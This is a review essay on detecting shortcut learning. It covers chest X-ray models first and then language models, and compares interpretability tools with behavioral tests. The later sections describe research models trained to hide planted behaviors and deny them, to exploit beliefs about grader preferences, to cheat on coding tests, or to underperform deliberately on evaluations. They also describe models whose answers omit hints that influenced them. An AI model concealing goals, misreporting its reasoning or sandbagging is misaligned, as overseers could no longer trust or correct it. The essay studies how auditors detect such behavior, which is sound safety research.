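A test at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning between infected and uninfected patients in both of their datasets. They also trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, and these networks still worked on images from new hospitals. If infected patients are more often men at both hospitals, a COVID-19 classifier can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

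DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on new data, and they argue that shared shortcuts could explain part of the rest, though they did not measure how much. Differences in image processing might also have caused some of the loss by making real signs harder for the networks to recognize. Because datasets can share shortcuts, a good external score can't rule them out.

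*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports similar failures for three COVID-19 networks trained on COVIDx, a public dataset. All three did much worse on outside data. Clinicians also reviewed 500 Grad-CAM heatmaps and found that many highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in both lungs that are typical of the disease. In one such case, the network's diagnosis was correct, with a probability of 0.938. The heatmaps used COVIDx test images, so the developers could have made them before testing on outside data. But without heatmaps from a sound network for comparison, it is hard to say how much emphasis on bone should have worried them.

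### Evidence from the original hospitals

A developer can find some shortcuts by dividing the original test data differently. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, from 2018, describes a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both hospitals combined and 0.815 at a third site, in Indiana. The network used the hospital as a shortcut, because pneumonia was much more common at one than at the other. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

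The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A pooled AUROC also compares patients from different hospitals, and a network can rank most of those pairs correctly if it recognizes the hospital. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help it rank patients within one hospital. The apparent drop in Indiana may therefore be due more to the inflated pooled score than to worse performance there, since the network did slightly better in Indiana than within either original hospital. Scoring the two hospitals separately would have raised the same concern without testing at a third.

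*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes an image model that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The same kind of image features also predicted 19 other variables, including the scanner model (1.00), the scanner's manufacturer (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Many of these variables were associated with fractures. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures better than the image did (0.89).

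To test whether the image model depended on such associations, the researchers matched patients with fractures to similar patients without them. The more variables they matched, the less the model could gain from recognizing anything other than the fracture.

| Test patients | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched by weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
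| Also matched by scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last score is close to chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It came from the hospital system where the researchers had trained the model, so they did not have to wait for the model to fail elsewhere. However, matching many variables at once does not show which of them the model used. People usually suspect the scanner because it can be identified perfectly from the images, but the model could also have used order priority or several weaker cues.

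This kind of reliance also affects doctors who use the model correctly. If the model has already taken the patient's age into account and the doctor then adjusts for age, it is counted twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

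Treatment can also leave a shortcut in the image. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray suggests that the patient has already been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, as Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Scoring the two groups separately exposed the problem, and this required only labels for the drains, not images from another hospital. The surgical ink on skin lesions, described earlier, is a similar trace of a doctor's judgment. In both cases the overall score overstates how well the model works for undiagnosed patients, who need it most. The drop in score does not by itself measure reliance on drains, though, because untreated cases may also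 be harder to see.

### Testing the dataset for contrast and sharpness

A shortcut can also be a property of the whole image rather than a distinct object such as a drain or a letter. X-ray machines, settings and software differ between hospitals, so the images differ in contrast and sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to look for these differences in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

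Researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. Since none of the images showed disease, a network that learned to tell the halves apart could only have learned contrast. They trained similar networks, or "detectives", for sharpness. They then tested each detective on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. To pass, a detective had to do no better than chance at separating the two groups in the original images, and separate them perfectly after the researchers altered one group. The scores were 0.47 to 0.56 on the original images and perfect on the altered ones.

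The detectives separated infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx with an AUROC of 0.84 by sharpness and 0.81 by contrast, although they had no training on COVID-19. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues treat these datasets as clean, though some of the scores differ slightly but reliably from the chance level of 0.5.

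They also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford data, then tested both on the three other datasets.

| Training data | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who chose a model by its internal score would pick the COVIDx model, which performs far worse everywhere else. The detectives' warning didn't depend on the external scores. But by 2023, studies had already reported that models trained on COVIDx failed on outside data, so the warning was about a known problem.

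The detectives also show only that a shortcut is available. COVIDx combines images from different sources, so it may contain other shortcuts, such as markers. Zhang and colleagues did not test how the COVIDx model responds when only contrast changes, though they could easily have done so with the software they already had for altering contrast.

### Information that a model encodes but may not use

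Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner perfectly from image features. A diagnostic network with such features may not use the scanner in its decisions, because a network preserves many properties of its input whether or not its final answer depends on them. They computed the features with a network trained on everyday photographs, before any training on fractures, and the scanner was already the main source of variation between X-rays.

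A small example makes the difference exact. Let a network's last layer hold two numbers, h1 for signs of disease and h2 for age, and let its output be

f = w1·h1 + w2·h2.

A linear probe trained to predict age succeeds as long as h2 is present, but the output depends on h2 only if w2 is not zero. So two networks with the same h1 and h2 but different values of w2 would produce identical probe results while relying on age to different degrees.

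In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) separated the information that real networks encode from the information they use. They trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays and gave each one a second output that predicted age. They could scale the training signal from this second output to make the shared layers encode age more strongly, or reverse it to make them discard age. They trained 125 networks, with five seeds for each of 25 settings, and measured how accurately a new linear predictor could read age from each.

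They then measured how much the diagnoses varied with age. For patients with effusion and for patients without it, they fitted a curve that gives the odds of a positive diagnosis at each age. If b₁ and b₀ are the slopes of the log odds in these two groups, the disparity is

s = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2,

and an age difference of ten years changes the odds by a factor of e^(10s). If a network uses age as a shortcut, s should grow as the network encodes age more strongly. If it encodes age without using it, s should not depend on the strength of the encoding.

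Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original data, on data they had biased so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the others, and on data with matched ages. A larger error in predicted age means that age is encoded more weakly, so a negative correlation between this error and s is a sign of a shortcut.

| Dataset | Average AUROC | Correlation between age error and disparity |
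|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased by age | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced by age | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The most direct comparison is between networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. A ten-year difference in age changed the odds by 1.6% in networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. A probe would have given about the same result for both groups. Brown and colleagues conclude that a network must encode an attribute such as age to use it as a shortcut, but that encoding it does not prove the network does so.

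They found a similar shortcut for race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. Some of the networks that encoded race less strongly were fairer without being less accurate. The result for a skin-condition model was less certain. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognizing acne in older people. Yet the correlation between encoding and disparity was only −0.18 (p = 0.07), so the researchers did not diagnose a shortcut. They suggest other possible causes, such as too few older patients with acne in the data. However, they did diagnose a shortcut in the original effusion data, where the correlation was −0.22 (p = 0.016). Because the two correlations are so close, the acne result leaves open whether age played a role.

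The test has a narrower purpose than most of the others. Because age can be a legitimate clue to disease, Brown and colleagues count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving performance much. They also test a way of training rather than a finished model, and a hospital that has bought a model can't produce 125 variants of it. The test also requires the patients' ages or races.

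*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods that try to separate disease information from shortcut information inside a network. Analyses of the internal representations revealed differences between methods that did not show up in the classification scores. Such an analysis can detect a change that doesn't affect accuracy, but an intervention is needed to establish that the change affects diagnoses.

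### Linear probes in MedCLIP

The paper by Pedersen and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from probes whether a model relies on a shortcut. They attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of the image network in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, without changing the network itself. The probes predicted disease, not the presence of a shortcut, and the researchers compared the probes' confidence for images with and without a suspected shortcut. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had suggested that local ones, such as a colored square, affect confidence in later layers, and that diffuse ones, such as noise, affect it in earlier layers.

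For collapsed lungs, the groups diverged from the 13th of the 16 blocks onward. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher if the image contained a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see this as a sign that the drain acts as a local shortcut. But they define confidence as how far the predicted probability is from 0.5 in either direction, so higher confidence could mean that the drain pushed the probe toward the wrong diagnosis or that the probe gave the right one a higher probability. Confidence for an enlarged heart also jumped at the 13th block, but they did not infer a shortcut in that case.

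The subgroup scores give little evidence that the final probe relied heavily on drains. Its AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains, 0.812 for images without and 0.839 overall. Every image in the drain group is labelled as having a drain, so the drain cannot help the probe rank those patients. If drains were a powerful shortcut, the overall score should be well above both group scores, as it was for the pneumonia network that recognized hospitals. According to the labels, 63% of patients with a collapsed lung and 46% of the others had a drain, so a classifier that used only the drain label would reach an AUROC of about 0.59.

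Those labels are unreliable. For patients without a collapsed lung, another network produced them, and they missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected. A second comparison, between two makes of X-ray machine, had only four patients with a collapsed lung in one group. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also trained new probes on a frozen network, so their results show what a simple classifier can do with MedCLIP's features, not how MedCLIP itself makes diagnoses.

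### Editing real X-rays

Editing an image directly tests whether a model uses a particular feature, but adding an enlarged heart to an X-ray is harder than swapping a letter. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool of the same name that makes such edits with a generative model. A user supplies a real X-ray and a short description of a finding, and the tool adds the finding while trying to preserve everything else. The researchers added single findings to normal X-rays and recorded how four existing models' predictions for other findings changed.

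All four models confused findings they should have treated separately. Ark+, a large chest X-ray model, was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its predictions for all the tested findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use signs of one illness as shortcuts for others. The researchers could test every pair of illnesses, so they didn't need to wait for performance to drop at a new hospital or know beforehand which illnesses a model confused.

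The result depends on whether the edits changed only the requested finding. A radiologist and a resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, and for the six findings that the researchers kept, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images. But most edits meant to add a different finding also produced an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images, and edits that added fluid in the lungs did so in 92%. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in these images may be correct.

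Diagnostic models could also be responding to traces of RoentMod's editing. Zhang and colleagues' detectives could tell normal X-rays made by RoentGen, the generator inside RoentMod, from real ones almost perfectly from their contrast. RoentMod may change the contrast less because it starts from a real X-ray, but it could still leave traces. Two of the four diagnostic models predicted fluid in the lungs more often whatever the researchers had added, which might be a side effect of the editing. Running X-rays through the editor without requesting a disease would help measure this effect. Cooke and colleagues themselves warn that the edits may include changes that people can't see.

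Training on edited images gives some independent support for their conclusion. It raised the AUROC by 3% to 19% on internal tests and improved results for five of six findings on external tests. The new model largely stopped confusing the findings, but training had partly replaced the shortcut with its opposite. The model tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present, because every edited training image had only one addition.

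### What published cases can show

| Case | Score on familiar data | What exposed the shortcut | Role of data from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | High | Heatmaps, then edited images | Revealed the failure first |
| Pneumonia, two hospitals | 0.931 | Hospital rates and separate scores | Reported alongside |
| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | 0.78 | Matched patients | None needed |
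| Chest drains (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.940 with drains, 0.770 without | Subgroup scores | None needed |
| Contrast and sharpness (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.00 | Detectives applied to the dataset | Similar models had already failed |
| Age and effusion (Brown and colleagues) | 0.88 | Varying how strongly networks encode age | None needed |

In several of these cases, behavioral probes and subgroup scores could expose a shortcut on familiar data if someone had recorded the relevant variable. Heatmaps have a weaker record. For COVID-19, they helped explain a failure researchers had already seen, and the review of 500 heatmaps appeared alongside poor results on outside data.

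These cases can't show how often any method succeeds, because researchers mostly write about shortcuts they have found. Suppose heatmaps reveal the shortcut in 10 of 100 flawed models, and researchers publish only those 10 cases. The literature would then contain ten successes and no failures. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose a set of models in advance, apply the same method to all of them, and record the results before testing the models at new hospitals.

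A few published checks favored the model. Badgeley and colleagues repeated their matching test on another team's hip-fracture model, which had an AUROC of 0.99, and its score did not fall. They had fewer variables to match, so the test was less demanding, but the result shows that matching doesn't make every model fail. The Henry Ford model's steady scores are similar evidence in favor of carefully assembled data, though a shortcut common to all the hospitals could also produce them.

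Many models never undergo such a check. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2026, describes a network that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia. The developers tested it at an independent hospital, but state that they did not make heatmaps or look for shortcuts by hiding markers, borders or areas outside the lungs. The earlier COVID-19 studies show why the external test alone cannot establish whether the model is sound.

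The cases in the table also come from research models. DeGrave told the Allen School that the COVID-19 networks his team had examined were probably used rarely or never in clinical care. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (2021) followed a different COVID-19 tool in live use across 12 US hospitals. The tool's AUROC was 0.70 during the early pilot and 0.70 again in weeks 8 to 19, and it stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 across the four quarters of the trial. This monitoring would catch a sudden failure, but a tool that relied on a stable shortcut, such as the way staff position sicker patients, could produce the same steady scores until a hospital changed its routine.

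## Language models: comparing internals with behavioral tests

A chest X-ray network takes one kind of image and returns one kind of answer, so a team that suspects it relies on chest drains knows which part of the image to edit and which output to measure. People give language models contracts, code, homework and jokes, and a benchmark of a few thousand questions covers very little of that range. A language model can also state reasons for its answers, but those reasons may have little to do with the features the model used.

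Many benchmark questions can be answered correctly in more than one way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recall of a memorized text, association between related words, and reasoning, which it defines as a search through intermediate steps. One of its examples asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are. A model can pick the correct option, "populated areas", by association alone. The method can also depend on the training data. A model that has seen thousands of similar mathematics problems may solve the next one by matching a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen three has to work it out, and both get the same mark for a correct answer.

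### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested how easily irrelevant text changes a model's answer. The exam has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Akimitsu made a second version of each problem by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but changes neither the correct answer nor the method. Thirty-eight language models answered every version five times, both with and without a request for an explanation. The evaluation is contrastive because the two versions of a problem differ only in the added passage.

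| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Correct answer, explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the stated reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

(The last three rows cover only responses to prompts that requested an explanation.)

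The passage lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the models' score on the original problems. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Models that reason step by step by default lost as much as models that can't. The explanations looked almost as good as before, so a reader who checked only whether they led to the stated answers would have noticed little. The models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals.

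The experiment had no version with an equally long passage on an obviously unrelated subject, so it can't show whether the apparent relevance misled the models or whether any extra text would have. Akimitsu releases the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, so few outsiders can check that every passage leaves the answer unchanged.

The models' scores on the original problems ranged from 27.4% to 83.4%, so the experiment doesn't compare equally accurate models. It does show that a score on the original problems can hide a strong dependence on irrelevant text. Anyone can measure this dependence without access to the model's internals.

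### Cues missing from the stated reasoning

To test whether a model's stated reasons are complete, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors option B, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it affects the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint affected the answer of a reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before the answer that the user sees. The hint appeared only in the train of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both the train of thought and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. In about two thirds of cases, therefore, the visible answer left out a hint that had influenced it.

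The train of thought did much better, but the study counted keyword references to the hint. If a model writes "the professor says B, but I should check", the text mentions the hint but doesn't acknowledge that it affected the answer. Results also depend heavily on the grading method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of cases as faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another model rated 82.6% as faithful. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

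Researchers can also ask a model whether a change to the prompt would change its answer, then make the change and check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to make such predictions about themselves. Their accuracy improved considerably and came close to that of a stronger outside model that saw only the conversation. But this improvement doesn't show that the models learned to inspect their own workings. When the researchers trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. A model's account of itself may therefore be a guess based on the same evidence an outsider has.

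### Features shared by two models

Since a model's own account of its reasons is unreliable, researchers look for changes in its internals. Model diffing compares two related models, usually one before and one after fine-tuning. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because networks seem to represent more features than they have numbers, with each number contributing to many features.

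A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It is a small network that rewrites an activation **a** as a much longer list **f** in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label, such as "recipes" or "legal language".

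A crosscoder does the same for two models together. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), it receives the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model side by side, 960 numbers from each, and describes both with one list of 30,720 features. Each feature has one set of weights for reconstructing the original model's activation and another for the fine-tuned model's. If the original model's weights are close to zero, the feature appears to be new. The same paper also trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two activations,

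Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_original,

so that it has to describe only what changed. Subtraction makes sense only if the numbers mean roughly the same thing in both models. As *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) points out, the activations of independently trained models don't line up in this way, which is one reason to use a crosscoder.

The penalty that keeps the list sparse can create differences that don't exist. In a common type of crosscoder, a feature costs more the more strongly it contributes to either model's reconstruction. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the original. For each model, the crosscoder chooses the reconstructed strength r that minimizes

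(strength − r)² + λr.

With λ = 1, the best values are 2.5 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. The concept looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although both models have it. To address this problem, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a crosscoder trained with the usual penalty to one that directly limits the number of active features. That limit removes the reason to shrink weak features to zero. Crosscoders can also miss real differences. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing training objectives aren't sensitive enough to pick up subtle changes from fine-tuning.

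Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when built on sparse autoencoder features. They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using either a language model's activations directly or the autoencoder's features. When they added the autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task, average performance fell slightly. On eight tasks they also changed the test data, for example by translating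 sentences into another language. The autoencoder probes often did worse on the changed data than logistic regression on the activations.

One of the failed probes had learned a shortcut of its own. It was meant to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, but one of its eight features responded to laboratory equipment. Keeping only the feature that another model ranked as most relevant raised the AUROC on translated sentences by 0.024. A developer who uses a probe to look for reliance shifts would have to check that the probe still works on the new data.

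### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

Some differences are large enough to find without a trained autoencoder. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to keep a word secret. One had trained only on lists of numbers, which were generated in a way that gave it a preference for cats.

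The method doesn't require any text about the purpose of the fine-tuning. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position they averaged the difference between the two models:

δ_j = average of (h_j, fine-tuned − h_j, original).

Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel, while what the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text remains. To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into a model's activations and recorded which words became likely. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When they asked that model for a joke about a barista, its answer mentioned coffee for cat lovers.

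A language model acting as investigator then used these results to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The researchers compared this investigator with others that could only send prompts to the two models.

| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Broad purpose found | Most details found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
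| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Identifying the "broad purpose" of fine-tuning is a modest standard. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the investigator only had to say that the fine-tuning concerned baking. Even so, an investigator using internals and no prompts did much better than one with 50 prompts, which is among the strongest results for internals over behavioral tests.

Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along δ with the original model's values. This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training documents, and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text.

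The trace faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts, no investigator's average grade exceeded the level for naming the broad purpose. Some models also learned the false facts less firmly, which may explain part of the fading. But fine-tuning a base model into a general chat assistant, which changes its behavior in many ways, left little or no readable trace. The method therefore works best on narrow fine-tuning and may miss the broader updates that developers usually release.

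### Differences in output probabilities

A model's outputs contain more information than its answers. Before it chooses the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which determines the token's probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores before and after fine-tuning:

Δ(v, x) = logit_fine-tuned(v, x) − logit_original(v, x),

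where v is a possible next token and x the text so far. In the recommended settings, they take the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens whose logits rise most at each position, and rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

This can reveal changes that don't alter any answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after "The weather today is" from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The logit rises by about 4.6, but the model still outputs "sunny", so churn would be zero. If the logit for "cake" also rises in many unrelated sentences, that suggests what the fine-tuning was about.

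Kocher and colleagues tested their method on models whose fine-tuning data contained increasing amounts of ordinary text. At every proportion, the method found more relevant words than the activation differences did, and an investigator given those words identified the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately. Access to internals was therefore unnecessary in this case, but the method needs the full logits from both models and a shared vocabulary, so a customer who sees only written answers could not use it.

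Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a copy of a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had built for an audit in 2025. Training had given the model 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward and had then taught it to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong, and another concerned the programming language Kotlin. The highest-ranked words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and Kocher and colleagues found words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

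That result looks better to someone who already knows the model's beliefs. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look but not what the model believes about Kotlin. Other matches, such as "math", "Tech" and "population", are common words that might have matched some belief coincidentally. Running the same comparison on a model without the beliefs would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. The choice of text also matters. Words for colors, which relate to a belief about Spanish answers, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

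### Differences in written answers

The simplest approach is to have a language model read two models' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this with a method based on sparse autoencoders. They collected pairs of models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and similar differences are grouped into hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables".

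They judged the hypotheses by three criteria. A good hypothesis should generalize to new prompts, tell the user something interesting, and be neither too specific ("uses the | character more") nor too vague ("gives better answers"). Generalization has two parts, which the researchers measured on 500 further prompts:

frequency = share of answer pairs in which the behavior appears in one model more than in the other,

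accuracy = share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model.

Both methods scored about the same for generalization and interest, but the simple method produced more abstract descriptions. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, both methods produced the hypothesis that its advice was harmful. That hypothesis was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the simple method detected that this model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected an undocumented rise in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%.

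Both methods missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. The assumption never showed in the answers to these prompts, so no method based only on those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have helped.

However, their study doesn't settle whether internals are more useful than outputs, because neither method examined the internals of the models being compared. The sparse autoencoder was applied to a third model that read their answers. The result shows that autoencoder features are no better than plain language for describing differences in text, but not how well an autoencoder would do on the compared models' own activations, as in the crosscoder studies.

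### Blind audits

An audit tests these tools more realistically, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In the 2025 audit of the model with 52 false beliefs, three of four human teams discovered its hidden objective of exploiting the graders' supposed preferences. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it when asked. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

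With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools also worked without access to the model's internals. One had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another made the audited model write the user's side of the conversation and reached 53.2%. Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had been trained on documents describing the behavior and taught to deny it with a milder method. They lowered success by between 3 and 4 points for models taught to deny it with the stronger method.

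The gain in the favorable group may be partly due to tuning. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training against confession, although they had tuned the outside tools on the same models. Results also depended on the kind of behavior. With chat alone, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits of one model. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, but two outside tools reached 15. For a model that praised only researchers at Anthropic, none of the internal tools helped, while having the model write the user's messages exposed the behavior in nearly every audit.

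Tools sometimes produced the right evidence without helping the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder identified features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Changing activations to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

An earlier test favored internal tools somewhat more. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracles beat other interpretability methods on three secret-keeping tasks and matched or beat the best behavioral method on two of them. That method was very simple. It had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

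Few of these studies show that ordinary benchmark scores stayed the same. Sheshadri and colleagues come closest, since three of their models kept on average 95.4% of the original model's performance on four benchmarks, mostly of instruction following. But these models also invented facts and went off topic more often. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes further benchmark tests on models from the same collection, and one commenter on that post interpreted the results as showing that the models were still as good assistants as before. The main results on activation differences and Diff Mining don't include benchmark scores. The model that gave risky financial advice wrote answers a seventh of their former length, a change its developer could easily have noticed without an audit.

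A separate 2025 audit examined models that deliberately did badly on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. Benchmark scores were part of the deception, so this problem differs from one in which a model's reasons for its decisions change while its score stays steady.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with activation oracles, activation differences, sparse autoencoders and a simpler method. The tools' success depended strongly and unpredictably on how the researchers had trained the model, even among models that showed the behavior equally often. Adding the behavior during a model's original post-training, instead of in a separate step afterwards, fairly often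 made it harder to find.

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviors that nobody had intended. An AI agent read a model's responses to real users' prompts, picked out something odd and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that the inputs 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs to a and b, so it had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

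The researchers then tested whether internals help predict such results. A second agent saw the conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents could also use activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two audited models and three families of predicting agent, and also after another AI had spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

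The tools usually detected both the feature and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The plain-language tool's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the effective edits. This may explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviors. A model's secret word stands out when it is active in a conversation that never mentions it, whereas a cause that appears in the prompt, such as the name "max", is expected to show up in the activations.

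The agents could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against interventions such as replacing Texas with California inside Claude. Some of the edits may also have been impossible to predict, and the researchers selected behaviors with a clear cause in the prompt. Internal tools would be most valuable where no prompt edit can reveal the cause, such as when a model's behavior may have been affected by an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. It is hard to know how far to trust the tools there, since nothing else can confirm the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioral tests miss.

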